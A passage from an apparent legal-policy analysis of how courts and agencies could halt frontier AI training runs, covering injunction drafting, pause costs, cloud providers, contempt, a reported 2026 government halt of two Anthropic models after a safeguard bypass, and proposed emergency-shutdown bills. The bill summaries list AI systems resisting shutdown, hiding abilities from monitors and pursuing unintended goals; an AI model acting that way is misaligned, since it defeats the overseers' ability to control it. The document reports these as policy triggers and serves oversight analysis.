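An agency that expects to reach court late should ask from the start for orders covering the model's use, release and further training, as well as an order to stop the run. A request only to stop the run would be worthless once the run had ended, while an order against using the model could still have an effect months later.

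## What a halt order says and how it is carried out

A judge who orders a halt has to describe the computation that must stop, the uses of the model that must also stop, the records the developer must keep, and what the developer must do to end the halt. An order only to "stop training the unreported model" would be easy to evade, because the cluster may be running many jobs, the model may not have a public name, and a copy of it could continue training in another building.

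### The rule against vague orders

Rule 65(d), reproduced in *Title VIII. Provisional and Final Remedies (Rules 64-71)*, requires every injunction and temporary restraining order to give its reasons and state its terms specifically. The order must describe the forbidden or required acts in reasonable detail, without referring to the complaint or another document.

In *Schmidt v. Lessard* (1974), the U.S. Supreme Court held that people who risk punishment for disobeying a court order need explicit notice of what it forbids. A trial court had told Wisconsin officials not to enforce "the present Wisconsin scheme" for committing people to mental hospitals, and the justices found that wording too vague. In a 1967 case about a dockworkers' union, the Court had overturned a contempt fine of $100,000 a day because the judge never explained which acts would violate his decree.

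A developer can't ignore an injunction because it thinks the judge misread the law. But the Third Circuit Court of Appeals explained in *Linwood T. Ford v. Edward Kammerer* (1971) that a party has to obey only as far as the order reasonably specifies the conduct. If an order merely repeated subsection (k) of the FRONTIER Act, forbidding the company to "develop a frontier model" without a disclosure statement, the developer might keep training while its lawyers argued about whether an unfinished model counts.

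### Which model and which uses

On day 43, the government might know where the chips are and roughly when the run began, but not what the developer calls the model. The order can identify the run by place, date and number of chips, then require the developer to supply the internal names under oath. It should also cover the weights wherever they are stored, because the developer could copy a checkpoint to another data center and resume training there.

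*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) distinguishes between restricting training, post-training (later stages such as reinforcement learning) and inference (running a trained model). A halt order has to address all three. Otherwise, the developer could move straight on to reinforcement learning or use the latest checkpoint to generate training data for a different model.

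Subsection (k) gives a court grounds to restrict all of these, since the ban in the U.S. House of Representatives text covers a model's use as well as its training, "in whole or in part." But a complete ban on use would go too far, because it would stop the developer from testing the checkpoint for dangerous abilities, which officials may want.

The developer should also have to keep its checkpoints, so that it can resume, and its logs, as evidence of the run's size.

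### An order for the example

Suppose the judge has decided to halt the run on day 43, perhaps because the developer ignored an earlier order to file. With the names, date and address filled in, the main terms could read:

> 1. Within two hours of receiving this order, the company shall save a checkpoint of the model it has been training since the date above, on about 100,000 chips at the address above, and shall stop that training.
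> 2. The company shall not resume that training anywhere, or train any model that starts from weights saved during it.
> 3. The company shall not use those weights, or give anyone else access to them, except to test the model's safety.
> 4. The company shall keep all checkpoints, training logs and records of computation from the run.
> 5. The company may use the chips for any work that paragraphs 2 and 3 do not forbid.
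> 6. Within 24 hours, an officer of the company shall state under oath when the training stopped, how many operations it had used, what the company calls the model, and where it keeps each copy of the weights.
> 7. Paragraphs 1 to 3 lapse once the company files a statement of its business names, office addresses, owners and points of contact, and the agency confirms that it is complete. They also lapse 24 hours after the filing if the agency has not told the court what is missing.

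The two-hour allowance lets engineers stop cleanly and adds only about 0.2 percent to the computation the run has already used. Paragraph 7 lists the contents of the disclosure statement because Rule 65(d) doesn't let the judge refer to another document instead. Under the bill, the list would also have to include certain former owners of a privately held company.

Without the automatic ending, a developer that had already complied would lose $9.6 million in idle time if it had to give two days' notice of a motion to lift the order. The 24-hour check covers completeness but not truth, because confirming who really owns a company can take weeks and the bill penalizes false statements separately. The order also leaves out the unpaid fee, which the government can collect later like any other debt.

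If the law required a notice about the run itself, paragraph 7 would instead list items such as the run's planned size and safety test schedule. Officials would then need more than a day to check the notice, and the halt would cost more.

### Stopping and restarting a run

Large training runs often stop and restart. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's experience with clusters the size of the one in the example. At that scale, some part fails about every 18 minutes. With ordinary methods, the whole job takes up to 10 minutes to recover each time, so the chips spend 44 percent of their time on useful training. The paper's method restarts only the affected group of chips while the others continue, which raises that figure to 80 percent.

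Smaller runs have also survived many interruptions. *GoCkpt* (2025) describes a run that needed more than 105 restarts and never went longer than 2.8 days without restarting. According to *MoFa* (2025), developers also interrupt runs deliberately to adjust training settings or move resources to other work, then resume from the last checkpoint.

To carry out the order, engineers would save a checkpoint, confirm it was complete, and end the job. The chips would then sit idle or return to a shared pool. To resume, the developer would reserve enough chips, reconnect them, load the checkpoint, and continue from the saved position in the data. Salpekar and colleagues found that reserving chips again could take up to five minutes, and reconnecting 98,000 of them about 200 seconds. The first training step could take several minutes instead of the usual 20 seconds.

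The main risk in a sudden stop is losing the work done since the last checkpoint. *PHOENIX* (2026) calculates this loss as the number of steps since the checkpoint multiplied by the time per step. Meta commonly saves a checkpoint every 100 steps, so cutting the power just before the next save would lose about 33 minutes of training. In the example, the lost training would cost about $111,000 and a 10-minute restart about $33,000. Saving a checkpoint just before stopping avoids nearly all of the $111,000 cost.

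*Checkmate* (2025) estimates that Meta spent up to $15 million, at Google Cloud prices, redoing work lost to 419 failures while training its largest Llama 3 model. Each failure wasted an average of 4,096 chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, the total would be about $3.4 million, less than the cost of leaving the example cluster idle for one day.

These studies measure interruptions of minutes or hours, not a month. After a longer pause, engineers might have to deal with changed software or find a new block of 100,000 chips. But stored weights don't deteriorate, so the developer would struggle to convince a judge that a pause would ruin the model.

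### What a 30-day pause costs

Almost all the expense of a long pause comes from the chips:

- 100,000 chips × 720 hours × $2 = $144 million

That figure assumes that the chips do nothing for 30 days. If they have other work for a share *u* of the pause, and that work is worth a share *v* of the usual $2 an hour, the cost falls to

> $144 million × (1 − *u* × *v*)

| Use of the chips during the pause | *u* | *v* | Cost |
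|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | $144 million |
| Rented out on interruptible terms | 1 | 0.1 to 0.4 | $86 million to $130 million |
| Idle for 5 days, then used for the developer's experiments | 0.83 | 0.75 | $54 million |
| Switched at once to equally valuable work | 1 | 1 | $0 |

The rental figures rely on *GoCkpt*, which reports that cloud capacity costs 60 to 90 percent less than the normal price when the owner can take it back at any time. A developer that didn't know when its halt would end might have to rent out its chips on those terms. The 75 percent value for experiments is only an illustration.

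Denain and Wu reported that final training runs account for a minority of what companies spend on computation for research and development, so a large developer will usually have other work for the idle chips. A judge should therefore treat $4.8 million a day as the most the idle chips could cost and ask the developer what else the chips could do. Even in the last row of the table, the model would be a month late, and that delay might hurt the developer more than the idle chips.

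### Who has to obey

Under Rule 65(d), an injunction binds the developer, its officers, agents, employees and lawyers, and anyone else "in active concert or participation" with them. It binds people only once they have actual notice, so the government would need to quickly notify the staff who run the cluster.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Regal Knitwear Co. v. National Labor Relations Board* (1945) explains that the rule is meant to keep a defendant from defeating an order by having someone else do the forbidden act. A company that took over the run to help the developer evade the halt would be in contempt. But a court can't punish people who act independently, so the order wouldn't stop a rival from training its own unreported model. Anyone unsure whether an order applies to a planned transaction can ask the judge to clarify it.

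#### A cloud provider

If the example run used rented chips, the quickest way to stop it might be for the cloud provider to shut off the cluster. Whether the order binds the provider depends on what counts as active concert.

A cloud provider's best precedent is the Seventh Circuit's *Blockowicz v. Williams* (2010). A family had won an injunction requiring two people to remove defamatory posts, and asked the court to enforce it against a website that refused to take the posts down. The appeals court declined because the site's operators had agreed to their terms of service with the posters before the injunction and had done nothing relevant since. A cloud provider could likewise argue that it signed its contract long before the halt order and has merely left the chips switched on.

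The government would cite *Arista Records, LLC v. Tkach* (S.D.N.Y. 2015), in which record companies obtained a TRO against a copy of the music site Grooveshark. The site kept changing web addresses, so the companies served the order on Cloudflare, which directed visitors to the site and made it load faster. Cloudflare argued that its service was passive and automatic, and that the site would survive without it. Judge Alison Nathan rejected both arguments, partly because Cloudflare had begun serving a new Grooveshark address after receiving the order. She held that Cloudflare's motives didn't matter, nor did the possibility that another company could replace it.

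Another federal judge reached a similar result in a case about the site MP3Skull. According to the Antonin Scalia Law School, she reasoned that every injunction automatically forbids outsiders to aid and abet the defendant. In a later court brief, the digital-rights group EFF (2022) argued that Rule 65 doesn't cover outside service providers without a "robust showing" of active concert.

A provider hosting a training run is closer to Cloudflare than to the website in *Blockowicz*. It supplies new computation every hour, and at one failure every 18 minutes, its staff or software would replace broken equipment dozens of times a day. Continuing this work after receiving the order would directly help the developer disobey it. The provider would have a better defense if it had leased out the whole building and the developer maintained the hardware itself.

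But a dispute over the provider's duties would take time. Judge Nathan ruled 20 days after the record companies served Cloudflare. She awarded no attorney's fees, partly because Cloudflare had a good-faith argument, so a provider may risk little by waiting for a ruling. The government should therefore serve the provider on the first day and immediately ask the judge to clarify the provider's duties.

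The government could also ask for a separate order under the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets federal courts issue orders needed to carry out their other orders. In *United States v. New York Telephone Co.* (1977), the Supreme Court let a judge make a telephone company help investigators record the numbers dialed on certain lines, although the company had done nothing wrong. Congress could avoid the uncertainty of relying on the Act by requiring large providers to cut off a customer when a court orders it, and to be able to do so quickly, as SB 1047 would have required.

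#### Chips or companies abroad

An American developer wouldn't necessarily escape the order by training abroad. In *Steele v. Bulova Watch Co.* (1952), the Supreme Court held that a federal court could order an American to stop selling counterfeit watches in Mexico. An injunction directs a person, so a judge in California can order a California company to stop a training run in Norway and punish it at home if it refuses. The developer might still argue that Congress didn't intend the reporting law to cover foreign training, since courts assume a statute applies only within the United States unless it clearly provides otherwise.

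A foreign developer whose chips are also abroad is much harder to reach. The court needs jurisdiction over the company, which may depend on its American offices or business, and it needs assets to seize if the company disobeys. Courts generally won't enforce another country's contempt fines. In practice, the order might affect only the developer's American staff, bank accounts and suppliers. In the Grooveshark case, for example, the record companies turned to an American supplier, Cloudflare, after the site began using a Swiss registrar.

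If a foreign developer rented its chips from an American provider, the court would have jurisdiction over the provider but perhaps not over the developer. That would be a problem because the provider's duty under Rule 65(d) depends on a valid order against the developer it is helping.

### Confirming that training has stopped

The simplest evidence is a sworn statement, because the officer who signs it can be prosecuted for perjury if it is false. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* with Everalbum, a photo-storage company, relies heavily on such statements. It also requires the company to keep compliance records and to answer the FTC's written requests under oath within ten days. A halt would need shorter deadlines, since the example run could perform another 3.5×10^25 operations in that time.

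The court should also get evidence from someone other than the developer. A cluster of this size would use more than 100 megawatts at full load, so the electricity supplier's records would clearly show it going idle. If the chips were rented, the provider's records would show when the developer released them.

Letting the chips do other work makes a halt cheaper but harder to verify. The data center's power use might hardly change, and an inspector would have to tell the forbidden run from permitted experiments. Barnett and colleagues, who considered much larger halts, see no technological hurdles to inspecting data centers or monitoring them from outside, but they consider software that monitors the computations themselves far less ready. A judge might therefore keep the chips idle for a day or two until an inspector has examined the job records, then allow other work.

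For a longer halt, the judge could appoint a technical monitor. The 2002 judgment that settled the government's antitrust case against Microsoft created a committee of three software experts with access to the company's source code. A monitor for a training run would need the job scheduler's records, the list of saved checkpoints and permission to question engineers. The FRONTIER Act gives private auditors similar access but lets the developer restrict their notes and require them to read sensitive material on its premises. The same limits would protect trade secrets during a halt.

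### Contempt

If training continued, the government would ask the judge to hold the developer in contempt. Civil contempt is meant to make a party obey or to compensate for the harm. The judge could impose daily fines or jail an executive until the developer complied. The government must show by clear and convincing evidence that the developer disobeyed. Under *Taggart v. Lorenzen* (2019), a court shouldn't hold a party in civil contempt if there was a fair ground of doubt about whether the order forbade its conduct, which is another reason to write the order precisely.

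To stop the run in the example quickly, a judge would have to start with a much larger fine than the one Twitter faced for handing over records from Donald Trump's account three days late. That contempt fine was $50,000 for the first day and doubled daily, and a federal appeals court upheld the $350,000 total in 2023. On the same schedule, the developer would owe about $51 million after ten days, only slightly more than the $48 million in idle time it had avoided.

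Criminal contempt punishes past disobedience. A prosecutor must prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the violation was willful, and a defendant facing serious punishment can demand a jury. A judge can't avoid those protections by calling a punishment civil. In *United Mine Workers v. Bagwell* (1994), the Supreme Court threw out $52 million in fines that a Virginia judge had imposed on a union, because the fines were criminal penalties and the union had not had a jury trial. If the developer defied the halt until day 90, daily fines could no longer stop the training, and criminal contempt would become the main way to punish the violation.

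Courts can enforce a permanent injunction for many years. In January 2026, the FTC asked a court to hold payment processors in contempt of a 2015 order (Mufarrige, 2026). An order covering a developer's future training runs could remain useful for just as long.

### Limits on use and orders to delete

If training ends before the court acts and the statute also covers use of the model, the judge could forbid release and ordinary internal use until the developer files the missing report, but allow safety testing. This works while the developer controls the weights, but if it has published them, an order can't recover the copies others have downloaded.

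A much harsher option is to make the developer delete the model. The FTC has done this in privacy cases when companies trained models on data they had obtained unlawfully. The law firm Mintz (2024) traces the practice to a 2019 case against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had harvested Facebook users' data. The FTC's 2021 settlement with Everalbum required the company to destroy any models developed even partly with certain users' facial data. The company had 90 days to do so and confirm it under oath, though it could keep material that the law required it to preserve as evidence. Everalbum agreed to these terms and gave up its right to challenge them in court, so the case doesn't show whether a judge would impose them on an unwilling developer.

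The argument for deletion is that a fine alone lets the violator keep what it gained. The JOLT Digest reported that FTC Commissioner Rohit Chopra contrasted the Everalbum settlement with fines of $170 million for Google and $5 billion for Facebook, which let both companies keep models built with improperly obtained data.

Deletion is hard for outsiders to verify. In April 2026, the AI company Clarifai certified that it had deleted 3 million photos it had received in 2014 from the dating site OkCupid, according to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026). It later told a member of Congress that it had also deleted the facial-recognition models trained on the photos, but it didn't answer questions about how many models it had deleted or how long it had used them.

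The FTC also seems less willing to order deletion than it was. Hughes and Whitford (2026) reported in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* that Commissioner Mark Meador described deleting data and algorithms as among "the more extreme measures." Ensor and Feldman (2026) reported in *What Businesses Offering AI Should Expect From The FTC* that in December 2025 the agency set aside a 2024 order against the AI writing company Rytr because the order unduly burdened AI innovation.

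Deletion would rarely suit a reporting failure. In the privacy cases, the companies had trained their models on data they had no right to use, and destroying the model was often the only sure way to remove it. A developer that failed to file a report may have obtained all its data and chips lawfully. It can still supply the missing information, and officials may need the model to verify that information. Deletion would also destroy the product of $432 million in chip time over a missing document, and an appeals court couldn't undo it.

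The case for deletion is stronger if the law makes training without notice unlawful and the developer deliberately hid the run. If the only penalty were a fine, a developer might pay it to keep a secret model. But a ban on using the model until officials have a full report removes much of the benefit of keeping it, and the court can lift the ban if the developer complies or wins its appeal. A court should consider deletion only if the developer keeps violating the ban or there is separate proof that the model is too dangerous to keep.

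## Halts ordered by an agency without a court

A company must obey an agency's halt order even if it plans to challenge it, so it bears any losses from an official's mistake until somebody reverses the order. The US government halted a frontier model this way in June 2026. Two House bills from July 2026 would give officials new powers to order such halts, while a bill drafted by Anthropic would require them to go to court instead.

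### The June 2026 halt of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two versions of one model on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon then found a way to word requests that got past Fable 5's safeguards. Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

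The two sides disagree about how serious the bypass was. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said it made a cyber weapon usable. Anthropic said it was narrow and had exposed only minor, previously known flaws that other public models could also find. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports Sacks's account that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model and the company refused. An unnamed official likewise told Axios that the administration had tried to get Anthropic to pause the release, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*.

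The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. It required a license before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, could use either model anywhere in the world. The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report, adds that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary. He imposed them "until further notice" and threatened civil and criminal penalties.

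Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company objected that one narrow bypass shouldn't be enough reason to recall a product that hundreds of millions of people could use. Anthropic had called for the government to have the power to block unsafe models, but it wanted that power to follow a statutory process "grounded in technical facts."

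#### The legal basis

The department had used an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it now needs a license for certain exports. Such a letter takes effect at once, without the published draft and public comments that a regulation normally requires. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the department fairly regularly sends these letters about chip exports to China, but calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that no other department had reviewed the letter and that the law didn't require such a review.

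The order's basis in export law is doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds in the letter: a statute on interim controls for emerging technologies, and a regulation meant to keep exports from military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these grounds to require a license for every foreigner in the world.

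A more basic problem is that using a model over the internet may not be an export, because the user receives answers but never the weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this with compiled software. Giving a foreigner in the United States a compiled program doesn't count as an export under the regulations, even though an expert could laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. The department could answer that foreign laboratories can train their own models on an American model's answers, a technique called distillation. But its export bureau had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software isn't an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which would have been unnecessary if the controls already covered it.

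Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, asked a federal court in Washington on June 23 to vacate the order, according to The Next Web (2026). The export-control statute exempts the department's decisions from ordinary judicial review of agency action, so a challenger mostly has to argue that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

#### How the halt ended

The halt ended through negotiation. On June 26 Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations but kept the right to change the list "at any time," according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On June 30, 18 days after the first letter, he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for these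 and future models, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026). The department could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises.

Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it also blocked more harmless coding requests. In the company's tests, every other model, including much weaker ones, could write the same exploit demonstration. These are Anthropic's own results, and the government never published the evidence behind its order, so outsiders can't tell whether the halt prevented anything.

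The agency's order in this case took 90 minutes, while the quickest court order described earlier, the FTC's against Simple Health, took two days. In the example run, an agency halt on day 40 would stop training with 50 of the 90 days left, or 56 percent of the run, compared with 37 percent for an injunction that took 17 days.

The deadline also made the halt broader than its stated target. The letter restricted access by foreign nationals, but Americans lost access too because Anthropic had no time to build a way to separate the two groups. A training run would be easier to target, since it is one job on one cluster and has no outside users. An export order could still disrupt it indirectly. Rozenshtein warned that restricting foreign employees' access to the weights might exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

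Critics focused on the lack of process. CEPA, a Washington think tank, objected that the government had reviewed Fable 5 before its release, then shut it down within 24 hours of a corporate complaint. R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of 'ad hoc' AI regulation* quotes Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer, two critics of AI regulation, who predicted that unexplained orders would make companies "slow-walk new models."

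The letter also gave the government leverage over other developers. President Trump's June 2 executive order had set up a voluntary system for developers to show the government new models before release. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had tools to limit a model's distribution if they didn't follow the system. OpenAI had already limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request. In mid-October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that the government still hadn't published the framework for these reviews, which he called a de facto licensing system.

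### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce act almost as quickly as Lutnick did in June, but it would require written reasons, deadlines and a hearing. Unlike the June letter, an emergency order could stop training and internal use as well as public access.

#### The required finding

The Secretary must find that a developer's work on a model, or the model's use, presents an "imminent catastrophic risk." The U.S. House text defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

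"Imminent" has a weaker meaning here than in ordinary speech. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk," so the risk must be present or close, but the disaster could be years away. A Secretary could argue that stolen weights create a risk today even if nobody is likely to build a weapon with them until next year. A developer would reply that this reading makes "imminent" almost meaningless, since nearly every foreseeable risk is already present. The courts would have to settle which reading is correct, and therefore whether section 8 was an emergency power or closer to a general power to suspend models.

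The finding must be in writing and give the facts and reasons behind it. If the Secretary has published methods for assessing such risks, the department must apply them. The Secretary must also consult the Under Secretary for AI Security but can overrule that official.

The largest developers would have to retain licensed outside assessors, who could provide evidence. An assessor that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours. This requirement helps little if the developer has also hidden the run from its assessor.

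#### From provisional order to final order

The Secretary can issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination, before making the full finding. The developer normally first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem and be heard. The Secretary can skip this step by explaining in writing that the risk is too imminent to wait, but must then promptly offer the developer a chance to fix the problem after serving the order.

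The order takes effect when the developer receives it. It must state what the developer has to stop, the deadline for stopping, and the conditions for lifting the order. It automatically covers modified versions of the model and later models trained in substantial part on its outputs. An injunction would include these protections against evasion only if the judge wrote them in.

The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days from the request to decide. At the hearing, the department must share the information it relied on and show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The Secretary may choose the hearing officer, so the department in effect reviews its own decision.

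A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. It ends sooner if the Secretary replaces it with a final order, or seven days after the hearing decision. A final order requires the full written finding and lasts up to 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, but must make a new finding on current facts each time. If the Secretary served a provisional order on day 40 of the example run, and everyone used all the time available, the dates would be:

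| Days after the run began | Event |
|---|---|
| 40 | The developer receives the provisional order and stops training |
| 50 | Last day to request a hearing |
| 80 | Last day for the Secretary's decision |
| 85 | The provisional order ends unless a final order has replaced it |
| 175 | A final order issued on day 85 ends unless the Secretary renews it |

The provisional order could cost the developer $216 million in idle chips, and the two orders together could cost $648 million. The developer could shorten the first stage by requesting a hearing immediately. The Secretary would then have to decide by day 70, and the provisional order would end by day 77 unless a final order replaced it. The developer could also apply at any time to have an order lifted, and the Secretary would have 14 days to answer.

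#### Court review and penalties

No court could review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one, except to hear a claim that section 8 or the Secretary's authority is unconstitutional. If the Secretary let a provisional order lapse after 45 days without issuing a final order, no court could ever decide whether the facts had justified it. Under section 8, Lutnick could have imposed an 18-day halt, as long as the one in June, without having to defend his evidence in court.

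The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which must set a schedule within 10 days. The judge can set the order aside if it is arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful. Under that standard, the judge asks whether the Secretary's decision was reasonable on the evidence, without deciding afresh whether the model is dangerous. The order stays in force during the challenge unless the judge suspends it.

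Disobeying an emergency order could cost up to $10 million for each day of each violation. That is about twice what the example developer would lose by leaving its chips idle, and 1,000 times the daily fine for training without a disclosure statement. A person who willfully violates an order could also go to prison for up to 10 years. The Attorney General could ask for an injunction too, on the easier terms described earlier.

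If Section 8 had been law in June, Lutnick would have had to describe the danger, tell Anthropic what would end the halt, and send four congressional committees a copy of the order within three days. He might also have struggled to connect a few minor software flaws to a disaster on the scale the bill requires. An essay in War on the Rocks proposes a stricter system, in which no restriction would last without an independently validated finding. Section 8 requires written findings and its orders lapse, but the Secretary's own department validates the findings.

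### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) would give a similar power to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the government's cybersecurity agency. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced it in the US House in July 2026. The Secretary could act only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred outside structured testing, so a prediction of danger wouldn't be enough.

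The bill lists four kinds of incident:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut a system down;
- unintended conduct by a system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- a system concealing an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism; and
- a "loss-of-control scenario," in which a system pursues a goal its developer or operator didn't intend.

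The second kind applies only after a disaster has happened, but the last could cover quite small events. A coding assistant that changed a safety setting without permission might qualify. The Secretary's response must be proportionate, so a minor event shouldn't lead to a complete shutdown.

The listed measures are to stop a system from answering requests, cut off some or all users, or shut the system down, all of which apply to systems that are already running. These are only examples, so the Secretary might try to order a halt to training after an incident inside the data center. But the bill covers companies that offer AI systems to outsiders and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous calendar year. If courts applied the revenue test to each model separately, a new model would never meet it, because it would have earned nothing the year before.

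Review would come faster than under the FRONTIER Act. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and if the Secretary doesn't respond within five days, the request counts as refused. The company can also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. The order stays in force during reconsideration, and disobeying it could cost the company up to $20 million a day. The Secretary must verify compliance through an audit, inspection, system data or another forensic review, a step section 8 doesn't include.

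The bill requires companies to report a covered incident within 15 days of learning of it. The Secretary may refer a violation to the Attorney General, who can sue for "appropriate relief." Failing to report an incident wouldn't allow the Secretary to order a shutdown, though the incident itself might.

### Anthropic's draft bill

On October 16, 2026, Politico published the confidential draft of a bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge before it could block a model. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the draft uses the same thresholds for harm as the FRONTIER Act. The risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and it would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Stanciuc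 describes a power to block a model's release or use, so it wouldn't stop the example run.

The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to outside evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that this makes a dangerous model very hard to block, perhaps harder than it is today. The draft would also prevent other federal agencies from suspending a model, and state legislatures and courts from doing so because of catastrophic risk.

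Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft tells the judge to consider the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of leaving it available. One more clause could fix that, and a judge might weigh both harms anyway when deciding how serious the risk was. The delay would be harder to fix. If a judge took 17 days to rule, as in Anthropic's suit against the Pentagon, people could keep using a dangerous model during that time. Under section 8, the model would be unavailable while the judge decided, and the developer would bear the loss if the Secretary was wrong.

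Critics also objected to the evidence the department would rely on. Evaluators could certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expected them to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding audits. Hashim said, though, that the draft had better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, containment failures and automated AI research.

Anthropic defended the draft as "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on" (TechSpot, *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*, 2026). Anthony Cimino, who leads its federal affairs team, conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. In a longer reply, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026), he explained that the company had written the draft because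 lawmakers wanted to see its existing proposals as a bill. The draft didn't include everything Anthropic wanted Congress to pass. Mowshowitz thought the reply dealt with details and missed the central problem.

Anthropic had good reason to want a judge involved, because in June it lost its two newest models for more than two weeks over evidence it considered trivial. But the draft removes the government's ability to act first in a real emergency. A better compromise would let an official stop a model for a few days and require a judge's approval for anything longer.

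### Arguing catastrophic risk in a reporting case

None of these halts depends on a missing report:

| Law, bill or draft | Ground for a halt | Who orders it | Training covered? | When a judge gets involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 letter | Export-control risk | Commerce | Not directly | After the halt, on narrow grounds |
| FRONTIER Act, section 8 | Imminent catastrophic risk | Commerce | Yes | After a final order |
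| AI Kill Switch Act | An incident that has occurred | Homeland Security | Not among the listed measures | After the order |
| Anthropic's draft | Foreseeable and imminent risk | A federal judge | Apparently not | Before the order |

In the example, the agency knows on day 40 that a filing is missing and that a very large cluster is in use. It has no evidence of an incident and little evidence about whether the run is dangerous. To stop the run, it would have to use the injunction clause in section 4 of the FRONTIER Act, and one sentence in section 8 could hinder that.

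Section 8(l) makes any federal limit on a frontier model, other than an emergency order, unenforceable if imminent catastrophic risk is a substantial part of the reason for it. Another law can authorize such a limit only if it expressly refers to section 8, which section 4's injunction clause does not do. The developer can sue in Washington to block an action that violates section 8(l).

Suppose the Attorney General asks a court in California to halt the unreported run and, to show irreparable harm, submits an expert's statement that the model may soon be able to help build a biological weapon. The developer objects under section 8(l) and files its own suit in Washington, so two courts are considering the same halt while the run continues.

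The government could answer that section 8(l) restricts only officials, and that a judge issues the injunction. This argument is weak because the Attorney General is an official and the lawsuit is an action meant to stop the training. The government could argue more plausibly that it is suing over the missing filing, and that the expert's statement only helps the judge choose a remedy. But if the judge would have refused a halt without that statement, the government would struggle to deny that catastrophic risk was a substantial part of its case.

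The government would be safest arguing only that officials are losing the chance to find out what the model can do. Section 8(l) shouldn't apply then, because the government wouldn't be claiming that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. But judges are less likely to accept this argument as proof of irreparable harm.

A state attorney general would have more freedom because section 8(l) binds only officials of the United States. An attorney general who had opted in could seek the same injunction under section 4 and present all the evidence of danger, unless a federal suit put the state's case on hold.

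If the government does have evidence of catastrophic risk, it should use both procedures separately. The Secretary could halt the run with a provisional order while the Attorney General sued only for the missing report. Congress could also remove the conflict by adding a sentence to section 8(l):

> This subsection does not bar an action under section 4(j) or limit the evidence of risk that a court may consider in that action.

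The rest of section 8(l) is worth keeping because it would stop officials from using another law to avoid section 8's deadlines and hearings. But it applies only when the official relies on a catastrophic risk. The June letter relied on possible use by foreign military intelligence, and a future Secretary could probably send a similar letter under the export laws. A developer might therefore get fewer procedural protections when the alleged danger was smaller.

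### Adding a missing report as a trigger

Congress could let an official halt a run simply because its developer hadn't reported it. The agency could check its files in minutes and wouldn't need to show that the run was dangerous. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) quotes Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, who suggested that someone assess each company's most capable models regularly, perhaps every quarter, because even unreleased ones can leak or be misused. Such assessments can't cover a model that officials don't know about, so a strong penalty for hiding one would help.

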